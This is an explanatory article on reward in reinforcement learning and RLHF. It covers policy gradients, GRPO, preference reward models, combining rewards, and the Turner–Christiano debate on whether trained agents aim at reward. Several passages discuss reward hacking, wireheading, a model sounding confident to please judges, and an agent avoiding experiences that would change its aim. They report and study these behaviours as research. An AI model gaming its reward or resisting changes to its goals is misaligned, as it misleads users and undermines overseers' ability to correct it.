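# What "Reward" Means in Reinforcement Learning, and How Several Rewards Are Combined into One Training Objective

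## How does a reward train a model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a number that scores what it did. Engineers have used it to train programs to play board games and robots to walk, and it is now a standard late stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers use the word "reward" in several senses, the narrowest of which is this number, also called the reward signal.

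A warehouse robot that has to fetch a box can serve as an example. The robot is the agent, each of its moves is an action, and the rule by which it picks the next move, usually a set of probabilities, is its policy. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that computes the reward signal: say −1 for every move and +10 for reaching the box. A route of three moves then earns −1, −1 and +9. The return is the sum of these rewards over time, so the three-move route has a return of 7 and a five-move route a return of 5. Designers often count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

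$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39 and the long one about 2.47. Discounting makes the gap proportionally larger because the long route's prize comes later.

Language models fit the same scheme. The policy is the model's distribution over responses to a prompt. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A researcher can treat each token as an action or the whole response as a single action, as Lambert notes many implementations do in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward usually comes once, when the response is complete. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets γ to 1 for this case because every response ends, so the sum stays finite, and because a token's position in the text is no reason to give it less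 weight.

### The policy-gradient update

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, written θ, which in a large model number in the billions. Training changes them so as to raise the expected reward J(θ), the average reward over the responses y that the model would give to a prompt x. Computing that average exactly would mean going through every possible response, which is hopeless. A small identity from calculus gets round the problem. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so that

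$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

The right-hand side, called the policy gradient, is an average over responses that the model produces, so sampling a few responses gives an estimate of it. Ronald Williams published the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992, and the methods that labs use on language models today descend from it.

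The formula multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by the reward. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make the response more likely. The reward scales that change, so a reward of 2 produces an update twice as large as a reward of 1 would, a reward of 0 produces no update, and a negative reward makes the response less likely. The update contains no information about why the response scored well or badly. When a response becomes more likely, other responses to the same prompt lose probability, because the total must stay at one. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the update also affects similar responses to other prompts.

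### Advantage, and the version used in GRPO

Raw rewards work poorly as multipliers. If a model can give two responses, which score 10 and 11, both get a strong push upwards. In a small sample, the one that happens to appear more often will gain, even if it is the worse one. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 first changes the pushes to −0.5 and +0.5, which depend only on the difference between the scores.

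The subtraction costs nothing in accuracy. The average of the log-probability gradient over all the model's responses is the gradient of their total probability, which is always 1, so the average is zero. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response therefore drops out of the expected update and changes only the noise. With the best-known choice of baseline, the multiplier becomes the advantage:

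$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here V(s) is the policy's expected return from situation s, and Q(s,a) is its expected return from s if it first takes action a. The advantage is positive when the action led to a higher return than the policy usually gets from s.

Someone still has to estimate V. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm of 2017 that became the standard for chatbots, does it with a second network, the critic, which predicts the return from each token onwards. PPO also clips its updates: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction that the advantage favours, the push stops. The critic is typically about as large as the model in training, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It keeps the clipping and drops the critic.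 The model answers the same question several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For example, a model might give four responses to a mathematics question, of which only the first is right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation (dividing by four inside the square root) is 0.433.

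| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward minus mean | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Every token of the first response then gets the multiplier 1.73, and every token of the others gets −0.58, including tokens in any correct steps in a wrong answer. Groups are larger in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's later paper on training a model to reason, used 16.

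In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the rewards and keeps only their pattern within the group. If the reward for a right answer is 10 instead of 1, the mean and the standard deviation both grow tenfold and the advantages don't change. This matters a good deal when several rewards share one update. The division also weights questions unequally. With two right answers out of four, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a single right answer gets a larger advantage than each of two would. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed leaving out the division. Lambert cautions that this gives less weight to the rare success on a hard question, which may be just the example worth learning from.

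When all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics before other kinds of reasoning, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Much of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked against a correct answer. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different model. No rule determines which is better, but most readers could pick one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a reward. Shen and colleagues describe its usual three stages.

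Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written demonstrations. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy, and they keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model.

The second stage produces the reward. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. To get from these choices to scores, RLHF borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

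$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. The judge picks a response with a one-point lead about 73% of the time, rising to 88% for two points and 95% for three. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these percentages, as Lambert points out, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The gap between two scores is meaningful, but it measures only how predictable the judges' choice is, so a trivial flaw that every judge notices can produce a wider gap than a serious one that half of them miss.

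The reward model is a network that learns to produce these scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. Training minimises the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

which is about 0.31 when the preferred response leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point. Because people's choices enter only through this loss, the reward model can go on to score new responses that no person has compared.

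In the third stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO updates the policy. The objective contains one more term:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If a response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, its log ratio is log 10, or about 2.3, so its penalty is 2.3β. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model only approximates its judges' preferences. If the policy moves far enough from the text the reward model was trained on, it can find responses that score highly without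 being any better, which is known as reward hacking or over-optimisation.

The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the exact solution for an idealised model that can represent any distribution. Each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by exp(R/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 2, the better one ends up 7.4 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 55 times as likely at β = 0.5. A real network only approximates this solution, but a smaller β still shifts it further towards high-reward responses. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

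That last equivalence fails under GRPO. RLHF with PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token before computing advantages. *DeepSeekMath* instead adds the penalty to the objective separately, which keeps the calculation of advantages simple. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group before combining them with the penalty, so doubling all the rewards does not change the balance between reward and drift.

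### Rewards that a program can check

When a question has an answer key, a program can compute the reward, so no one needs to train a reward model. Researchers call such rewards verifiable. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards alone. For math problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek also gave a second reward when the model put its reasoning inside the required tags, and added the two rewards with equal weight. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

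DeepSeek used rules rather than learned rewards for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit reward models in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes more computing power. It still needed learned rewards for general requests, where helpfulness and harmlessness can't be checked against a correct answer. It trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another language model, and its safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

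The choice of reward also affects the KL penalty. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, where the reward came from a learned model. *Reasoning Curriculum*, which rewards only correctness, omits the penalty to encourage exploration. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which studies models that call tools while solving mathematics problems, uses a rule-based verifier and also omits the penalty. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common as labs have moved towards verifiable rewards. This is probably partly because a policy has less to gain from drifting when there is no reward model with errors to exploit.

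However, a rule rewards only what it tests. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and neither of its two rewards penalized this. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a third reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance.

### When there is more than one reward

A vector reward has a separate number for each objective, such as a correct answer and consistent language. A response with the right answer and 80% of its words in the target language would have the reward (1, 0.8).

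A weighted sum turns the vector into a scalar reward, a single number, by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding the results. Li and colleagues train one Bradley–Terry reward model per objective and use a weighted sum of their outputs in place of the single reward in ordinary RLHF. The ratio of the weights sets the trade-off between objectives. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, one point on the first objective counts as much as four on the second.

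The Pareto front is the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Suppose three models average (0.80, 0.90), (0.85, 0.70) and (0.75, 0.85) on two objectives. The first two are on the front, but the third is not, because the first scores higher on both objectives.

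## What different things does the word "reward" name?

Researchers use the word "reward" for several kinds of quantity. They place it in the world outside the agent, in a designer's code, in an animal's brain or in a trained network, and they differ on who or what supplies it. A weighted sum can add any two rewards as numbers, but whether the total makes sense depends on what kind of quantity each one is.

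One example can illustrate all of these uses. A user asks a chatbot how to store cooked rice, the chatbot answers, and the training program records a reward of 0.8.

### A number that defines the task

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) starts from the field's standard textbook, where Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximise a numerical reward signal". The environment supplies this number at each step, and the agent's only objective is a high total. The reward therefore defines the problem, so a warehouse robot with a new reward function has a new task, even if the robot and the warehouse stay the same. Sutton's reward hypothesis is the further claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising such a total.

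Under this definition, "better" means "earns more reward". An answer that earns 0.8 is therefore better than one that earns 0.7, and the 0.8 cannot be wrong because it is not an estimate of anything else.

"Environment" here is a technical term for everything that the agent can't change at will. It includes a robot's motors and sensors, as well as whatever computes the reward, even if that sits inside the robot's body. The agent may know exactly how the reward function works, but it can't rewrite it. For a chatbot in training, the environment includes the software that scores its answers.

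The size of rewards and returns depends on how someone sets up the task. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced. One reward function gives +1 for every step that the pole stays up. Another gives 0 until the pole falls, then −1, and discounts later rewards by a factor of γ = 0.99 per step. If the pole falls after 100 steps, the return is 100 under the first rule and about −0.37 under the second. Under both rules, the return is highest if the pole never falls.

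The two rules can rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose a steady policy always keeps the pole up for 100 steps, while an erratic one drops it immediately half the time and keeps it up for 300 steps the other half. The erratic policy has the higher average return under the +1 rule (150 against 100), but the steady policy has the higher average return under the −1 rule (−0.37 against −0.52). The two reward functions therefore set different tasks, even though "keep the pole up" describes both.

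Researchers also define the general framework differently, disagreeing, for example, on whether the agent or the environment moves first and which numbers can serve as rewards. Most assume that these details don't matter. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander and Pedersen, examines that assumption. A framework that allowed only the reward 0 would clearly be weaker than the usual ones, since every agent would earn the same. It is much less obvious whether a framework limited to 0 and 1 is weaker than one that allows any whole number, or any fraction.

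Some differences in which rewards a framework allows do not affect how agents compare. For example, if one framework allows all whole numbers and another only even ones, a small program can convert between them by doubling or halving every reward, and the better of two agents stays better. Alexander and Pedersen generalize this idea into a test. It requires a way to convert agents from framework F to framework G, and environments from G back to F, without ever changing which of two agents earns more.

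They apply the test to four frameworks that differ only in whether the agent and the environment are deterministic (always responding to the same history in the same way) or stochastic (choosing at random with set probabilities). No such conversion exists between some of these frameworks. Passing the test is enough to preserve the ranking of agents on one measure of intelligence, but there may be other ways to preserve it, so failing the test doesn't prove that two frameworks differ in every sense that matters. Some of the proofs also rely on whole-number rewards. Still, practitioners use all four combinations, while most of the theory covers only the one in which both the agent and the environment are stochastic.

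### A designer's statement of a goal

The textbook definition takes the reward as given, but in practice someone has to write it. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls this the Reward Problem. He distinguishes it from the RL Problem of maximising a given reward without needing too much data. He thinks the Reward Problem is more urgent for anyone who wants to use reinforcement learning outside games and simulations. If a person has to program a new reward function for every new task, the method won't scale to the real world.

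His examples are well-known successes. In 2016, DeepMind's program for the board game Go received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other step. Even here, the designers had to choose a rule set that a computer could apply to any game, because Go's rule sets disagree in rare cases about who has won.

For Dota 2, an online game between two teams of five, OpenAI used a weighted sum of several signals from the game as the reward. Dota experts chose the signals and weights at the start of the project, based on what they thought was important, and the team adjusted them a few times afterwards. OpenAI also tried a reward based only on winning or losing. That version learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress levelled off for a while partway through training.

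Sony's program for the racing game Gran Turismo earned reward for its speed around the track and lost reward when it left the track, hit a wall or lost traction. If an opponent was fast enough, the program learned to follow it, because it could earn plenty of reward for speed that way without risking a crash. After the designers added a reward for passing, the program learned to overtake.

Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding steps on the way to a goal. A chess program that earns reward for captures may learn to take pieces and still lose the game. OpenAI and Sony both rewarded such steps anyway, because their programs learned faster, and both had to set the weights by hand. Each weight in OpenAI's Dota reward was a judgement about how much one event in the game was worth compared with another.

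If the 0.8 for the rice answer is a designer's reward, it estimates how well the answer does what the designer wants. Perhaps the scoring rule gives 0.5 for answering the question, 0.3 for clear wording and 0.2 for brevity, and the answer missed only the 0.2 because it was too long. The estimate can be wrong because the rule doesn't score food safety, so an answer that could make someone ill might also get 0.8.

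According to Mathewson, reward comes from "humans": at first game designers and researchers, then experts in fields such as racing, and more recently large groups of non-experts who compare examples of behaviour. They don't always write the reward as code. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a reward function that would lead to the behaviour observed in an expert. The result is only a hypothesis about what the expert was trying to do, because many different reward functions can lead to similar behaviour.

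The claim that rewards come from humans is only loosely true of current practice. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward on another language model's verdicts, so human judgement entered only indirectly, through how people had trained and instructed that model.

### A signal computed inside the agent

No designer writes an animal's reward function. Food and water come from outside, but the animal's own nervous system turns them into reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) therefore calls the usual picture, in which reward arrives from the outside world, "seriously misleading" for animals. In the paper's version, the organism contains both the learner and a "critic" that evaluates what happens. The critic is still part of the learner's environment in the textbook's sense, because it is outside the learner.

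For animals, evolution built the critic. Singh and colleagues use this to define what makes a reward function good:

$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[ F\big(h(A, r, e)\big) \right]$$

Here A is a learning agent, r is one of the reward functions available to it, and e is an environment drawn at random from those the agent might face. The history h is everything that happens as A learns in e with reward r, and the fitness function F scores h. The best reward function is the one that gives the agent the highest expected fitness. The agent learns only from r, which need not resemble F, and F is used to evaluate the result from outside.

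They tested the idea in a simulated grid of 36 squares that barriers divide into four rooms. One corner holds food and another holds water, and the two corners change from one simulated life to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking doesn't add fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so it has to keep going back to the water.

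The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. For each one they simulated lifetimes of 75,000 steps and measured the average fitness. The best reward function looked like this:

| Agent's condition | Fitness per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
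| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, which is nearly all the time, its reward is 0.04 lower on each step when it is also thirsty. Many reward functions led to higher fitness than the best one that depended only on hunger, and all of them penalized thirst. Fitness peaked fairly sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life but still led to low fitness, because they made drinking too attractive.

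The penalty probably helps because it speeds up learning. The agents used Q-learning, an algorithm that in theory finds the best policy for any such reward given unlimited time. Within a limited lifetime, an agent that is also penalized for thirst can learn to look for water before it has learned that water makes eating possible. The best reward function therefore depends on the learner too, and a faster or slower learner might need a different penalty.

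The Dota and Gran Turismo designers did something similar by hand. They wanted a program that would win, and they wrote a reward that would produce one within the training time they had. In Singh and colleagues' terms, winning was the fitness function and the weighted mix of signals was the reward function.

Mathewson notes a drawback of moving the reward inside the agent. Researchers can compare agents by how much reward they collect if all of them receive the same reward from outside, but not if each agent has its own reward function. A separate fitness function restores a common standard, but someone has to choose it. Evolution supplied one for animals. In the grid experiment, the researchers wrote it themselves, so to that extent the reward still came from humans.

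For the chatbot, fitness might be the share of users who get a correct answer after the model's release. The 0.8 is then a training aid, and it is a good one if training on such scores raises that share, even if the 0.8 doesn't match the quality of the answer. For example, a developer could reasonably give 0.8 to a half-right answer early in training to reinforce partial progress.

### Reward in psychology and neuroscience

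The word "reward" came into reinforcement learning from the study of animal behaviour. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it to research on operant conditioning, in which animals learn from the consequences of their actions. It also traces the word to Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, which holds that animals repeat actions that have satisfying results.

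Psychologists distinguish primary rewards, which animals evolved to respond to, from secondary rewards, which they learn to respond to. Food is a primary reward, and a sound that regularly comes before food can become a secondary one. When Singh and colleagues apply this distinction to reinforcement learning, the reward function provides the primary rewards, and the value function V, the agent's learned estimate of future return, provides the secondary ones. In their grid world, the reward function reflects what is true in every environment, such as the need for water, while each agent's value function reflects where the water is in its own environment. Singh and colleagues count curiosity and play as primary, because animals explore even when exploring has never led to food.

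Neuroscientists looking for a reward signal in the brain found neurons whose response to a reward depends on whether the animal expects it. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded the activity of monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Many of these neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received an unexpected drop of apple juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light signalled the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey pressed the wrong lever and got nothing, their firing fell below its normal rate at about the time the juice would have come.

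This pattern fits a quantity that reinforcement learning algorithms had already been using, the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The error is the reward r plus the discounted value of the new situation s′, minus the value of the old situation s. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 1. Before any learning, all values are 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the light has a value of 1. The error is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when the light comes on and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

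A burst of dopamine therefore seems to signal the difference between what the animal expected and what it got. The nearest equivalent in chatbot training is the advantage, which is also the result minus an expectation. The match is imperfect, because when juice comes earlier than usual, the simple version of the model predicts a dip in dopamine activity at the usual time, but none occurs. Different groups of dopamine neurons also respond differently, and the brain probably has no single master reward signal. Sutton and Barto regard the reward in their equations as a summary of many signals from many brain systems.

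The neuroscientist Kent Berridge divides reward further into learning, liking (the pleasure of getting something) and wanting (the pull towards it). In his experiments, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food but still made the usual facial expressions of enjoyment when they tasted something sweet. They seem to have still liked food but wanted it much less.

If the chatbot's usual score on such questions is 0.9, a reward of 0.8 produces an error of −0.1, and training makes the answer less likely. Psychologists define reward and punishment by their effect on behaviour, so in their sense the 0.8 was a mild punishment. If the usual score is 0.5, the same 0.8 makes the answer more likely. Neither result is evidence that the model liked or wanted anything. Whether a trained model comes to pursue reward is a separate question.

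For a computer scientist, reinforcement learning is a class of problems and algorithms. For a psychologist, it is a way in which people and animals learn, and for a neuroscientist, it can be a particular network in the brain. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins, in *What do reinforcement learning models measure*, warn that these differences cause problems when researchers interpret findings or apply them in another field. They argue that even within cognitive science, researchers too often assume that a model's results on one task or group of people will hold for others, despite evidence that they often don't.

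### A score learned from people's preferences

RLHF takes its reward from people's choices between responses. Lambert and colleagues argue that this treats costs, rewards and preferences as the same kind of thing, although they come from different fields with different assumptions. Engineers in control theory minimise a cost, such as the energy a machine uses during a task. Psychologists contributed the idea of reward as a scale of how good an action is. Preferences come from philosophy and economics. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 advised readers to weigh how good or bad an outcome is together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed this way, and Frank Ramsey made the idea quantitative in 1931.

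Costs and preferences are mathematically easy to convert into rewards. Multiplying a cost by −1 gives a reward, and the Bradley–Terry model turns preferences into scores. But Lambert and colleagues think that assumptions that are safe for costs fail for preferences. A cost function always gives the same value for the same action in the same situation, whereas people's preferences change over time. Most cost functions also imply a definite best behaviour, such as the route that uses the least energy, but a model of human preferences does not.

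Not everyone accepts that preferences can be measured. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences and about one another's, which makes any measurement depend on the setting. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Some behavioural economists go further and suggest that preferences may not exist as such, and that the term may be a convenient way to describe a mixture of habits, social norms, duties and legal limits.

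A trained reward model does behave like an ordinary reward function. Its parameters normally stay fixed while the policy trains, so the same answer to the same prompt gets the same score every time, and the update works as it would with any other number. People's preferences still change and conflict, but this isn't visible in the scores because the reward model has already been trained to fit one set of scores to many people's choices. The objection is therefore mainly to reading the scores as a record of what people value. Lambert and colleagues themselves describe reward models as targets for optimisation and caution against treating them as accurate representations of human values.

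As a preference score, the 0.8 for the rice answer is meaningful only relative to another score, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If a second answer to the same question scores 0, the reward model predicts that a judge would choose the 0.8 answer 69% of the time. This prediction is about the kind of people who supplied the comparisons, at the time they supplied them.

### Adding rewards of different kinds

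The confusion causes practical problems when developers add rewards together. Suppose a user asks the chatbot for a computer program, and the developers add two rewards with equal weights. One is the share of tests the program passes, and the other is a preference score from a reward model.

| | Share of tests passed | Preference score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Program B | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

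Program A scores 0.8 in both columns, but the two scores measure different things. The test score means that A passed eight out of ten tests. The preference score is meaningful only in comparison with program B's 1.3. B's lead of 0.5 means that the reward model predicts judges will choose B about 62% of the time. When the two scores are added, that modest lead outweighs B's three extra failed tests, so training favours B.

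Equal weights make one point of test reward count as much as one point of preference reward, but what a point represents depends on each reward's units. A point of test reward is the difference between failing every test and passing them all. A point of preference reward is the difference between judges splitting evenly between two programs and choosing one of them 73% of the time. The developers may never have considered whether these differences should count equally.

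The rate also depends on how consistent the judges are. If they had been less consistent, the reward model would have learned smaller gaps between its scores. If the preference scores were half as large, A's total would be 1.2 and B's 1.15, and training would favour A, although neither program had changed.

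## Is reward the thing a trained agent aims at?

In textbook reinforcement learning, reward is both the signal that drives an agent's updates and the thing the agent tries to get. The first is true of any system that uses the update rule, but the second can be false of the trained agent. A chatbot that aims at reward will give up other things, such as answering correctly or following the user's instructions, to get a higher score. A chatbot that doesn't aim at reward may just have habits that earned reward in the past.

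### The puzzle of reward

The same problem arises for people. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in a person corresponds to the reward function, and identifies two demands on the answer. The functional demand is that reward must supply the signals that update what a person values, so it should be simple enough to be innate. The normative demand is that reward must also be what the person ultimately tries to achieve. He calls the difficulty of meeting both the "puzzle of reward".

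One standard answer, nativism, identifies reward with innate signals from things like high-calorie food, sex and injury. This suits the learning algorithms, which need a simple and stable number. But it treats science, love and ambition as mere means of getting more of those signals. It also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signals directly, which researchers call wireheading. People sometimes behave a little like this, as when they scroll compulsively on their phones, but they regard it as a problem and can resist it.

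The goal-based view instead identifies reward with achieving what a person has come to want for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children thrive. But people learn such goals, and learning needs a target. If that target is itself a learned goal, then how the person learned it also needs explaining. A lifelong ambition to prove a theorem also works very differently from a taste of sugar, and it is hard to see how both could be the same kind of update signal.

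De Font-Reaulx's own answer, evidentialism, is that the reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the agent aims at basic value. He compares this with sight. The brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is of the distance, not of the signals. He doesn't claim that basic value exists outside the mind. If someone lives for holiness, that aim can explain his behaviour even if nothing is holy.

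In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ* (unrelated to a network's parameters) fixes the basic value u of each step. The agent never observes θ*, only a signal o after each step. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value. An agent can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ*, or it can simply put o in place of the reward in the temporal-difference error. With the second method, its value estimates converge on the correct ones if the signal is right on average for every kind of step:

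$$\mathbb{E}\left[o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta^*\right] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This result assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for each situation. If a meal has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the errors cancel and the agent learns the right value. In de Font-Reaulx's example of failure, the agent's basic value is healthy eating but its signal is sugar. If a cake has a basic value of −0.5 but always produces a signal of 1, the agent's estimate will settle at 1, and eating more cakes won't correct it.

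People can correct such estimates by thinking. Someone who wants a doughnut may read that it has 600 calories and want it less. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead either, because it would know that a signal it produced itself is misleading evidence.

That conclusion does not follow from the convergence condition alone. The simple algorithm computes the same estimates whether its input is reward or only evidence of value, so it would learn to press the button. An agent can discount signals it has produced itself only if it also models where its signals come from. The policy-gradient updates in chatbot training make no such correction.

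### Turner's argument

The best-known argument against treating reward as an artificial agent's goal is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

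In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a trash can. The robot's network is processing trash and trash cans at the time, so the updates strengthen the computations that recognise trash and steer the robot towards it. The network may later come to represent the fact that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason why the robot would then seize the button, since no earlier update strengthened a tendency to pursue it. Likewise, nobody would expect a robot trained in a blue room to start pursuing blue walls.

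One objection is that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, but Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when trash lands in the can, a policy that aims at clearing up trash scores as well as one that aims at reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly pursue other things. An intelligent agent that already cares about trash would also have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train it to care about something else.

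Human behaviour gives the argument some support. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Steve Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn as the brain does, points out that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but people choose plans by their learned estimates of value, which are low for plans that involve taking it. Some people with an addiction take medicines that block the drug's effect.

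Turner later added that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods adjust the policy directly, without learning a model of the environment to plan with. He also said he hadn't yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers train chatbots.

### What the update rule implies

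Turner also claims that a reward isn't a statement of how good an outcome is. The update rule partly supports him. If a designer adds the same constant to the reward for every response, the expected update doesn't change, because the constant drops out just as a baseline does. Suppose a model has two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and the designer subtracts 5 from both. The rewards are now −4 and −5, so training lowers the probability of whichever response the model samples. It lowers the second response's probability more, and because the two probabilities must sum to one, the first still gains exactly as much on average as before. A model could therefore receive only negative rewards and learn the same behaviour, so a negative reward doesn't by itself mean that a response was bad.

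The constant added to the reward can even differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 5 to every reward for cooking questions but not history questions leaves the expected update unchanged. But an agent that aimed at reward for its own sake, and could choose its questions, would have a new reason to prefer the cooking questions.

This invariance holds only when the constant is added once per response or episode. In the warehouse example, where the robot gets −1 for every move, adding 2 to the reward for each move would give the robot more reward for wandering than for fetching the box.

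The argument also doesn't rule out that the differences between rewards express preferences. Utility, the standard measure in decision theory of how much an agent prefers an outcome, has an arbitrary zero too, since adding a constant to every utility changes no choice. A better reason for doubt is that designers often choose rewards because they help the agent learn. In Singh and colleagues' grid world, for example, the best reward function penalized thirst even though thirst didn't directly reduce fitness.

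### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, replied in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will favour the first policy over time.

Whether an agent benefits from aiming at reward depends on how closely the reward matches the task. In Turner's example they match perfectly, so aiming at reward brings no advantage. The match is imperfect in RLHF, and Lukas Finnveden noted in the same discussion that a model can almost always get slightly more reward by working out which answer the human judge will score highest. For instance, if judges tend to favour confident answers, a model that only tries to be accurate will get less reward than one that also tries to sound sure.

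Byrnes answered that the order of events matters too. If the first rewards fit both "complete the task" and "get reward", an agent may come to aim at either or both. An agent that aims at the task and becomes sophisticated enough might avoid experiences that would change its aim. Christiano thought this would work only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Byrnes countered that other features of training, such as regularization (a penalty that discourages complicated or extreme solutions), can favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

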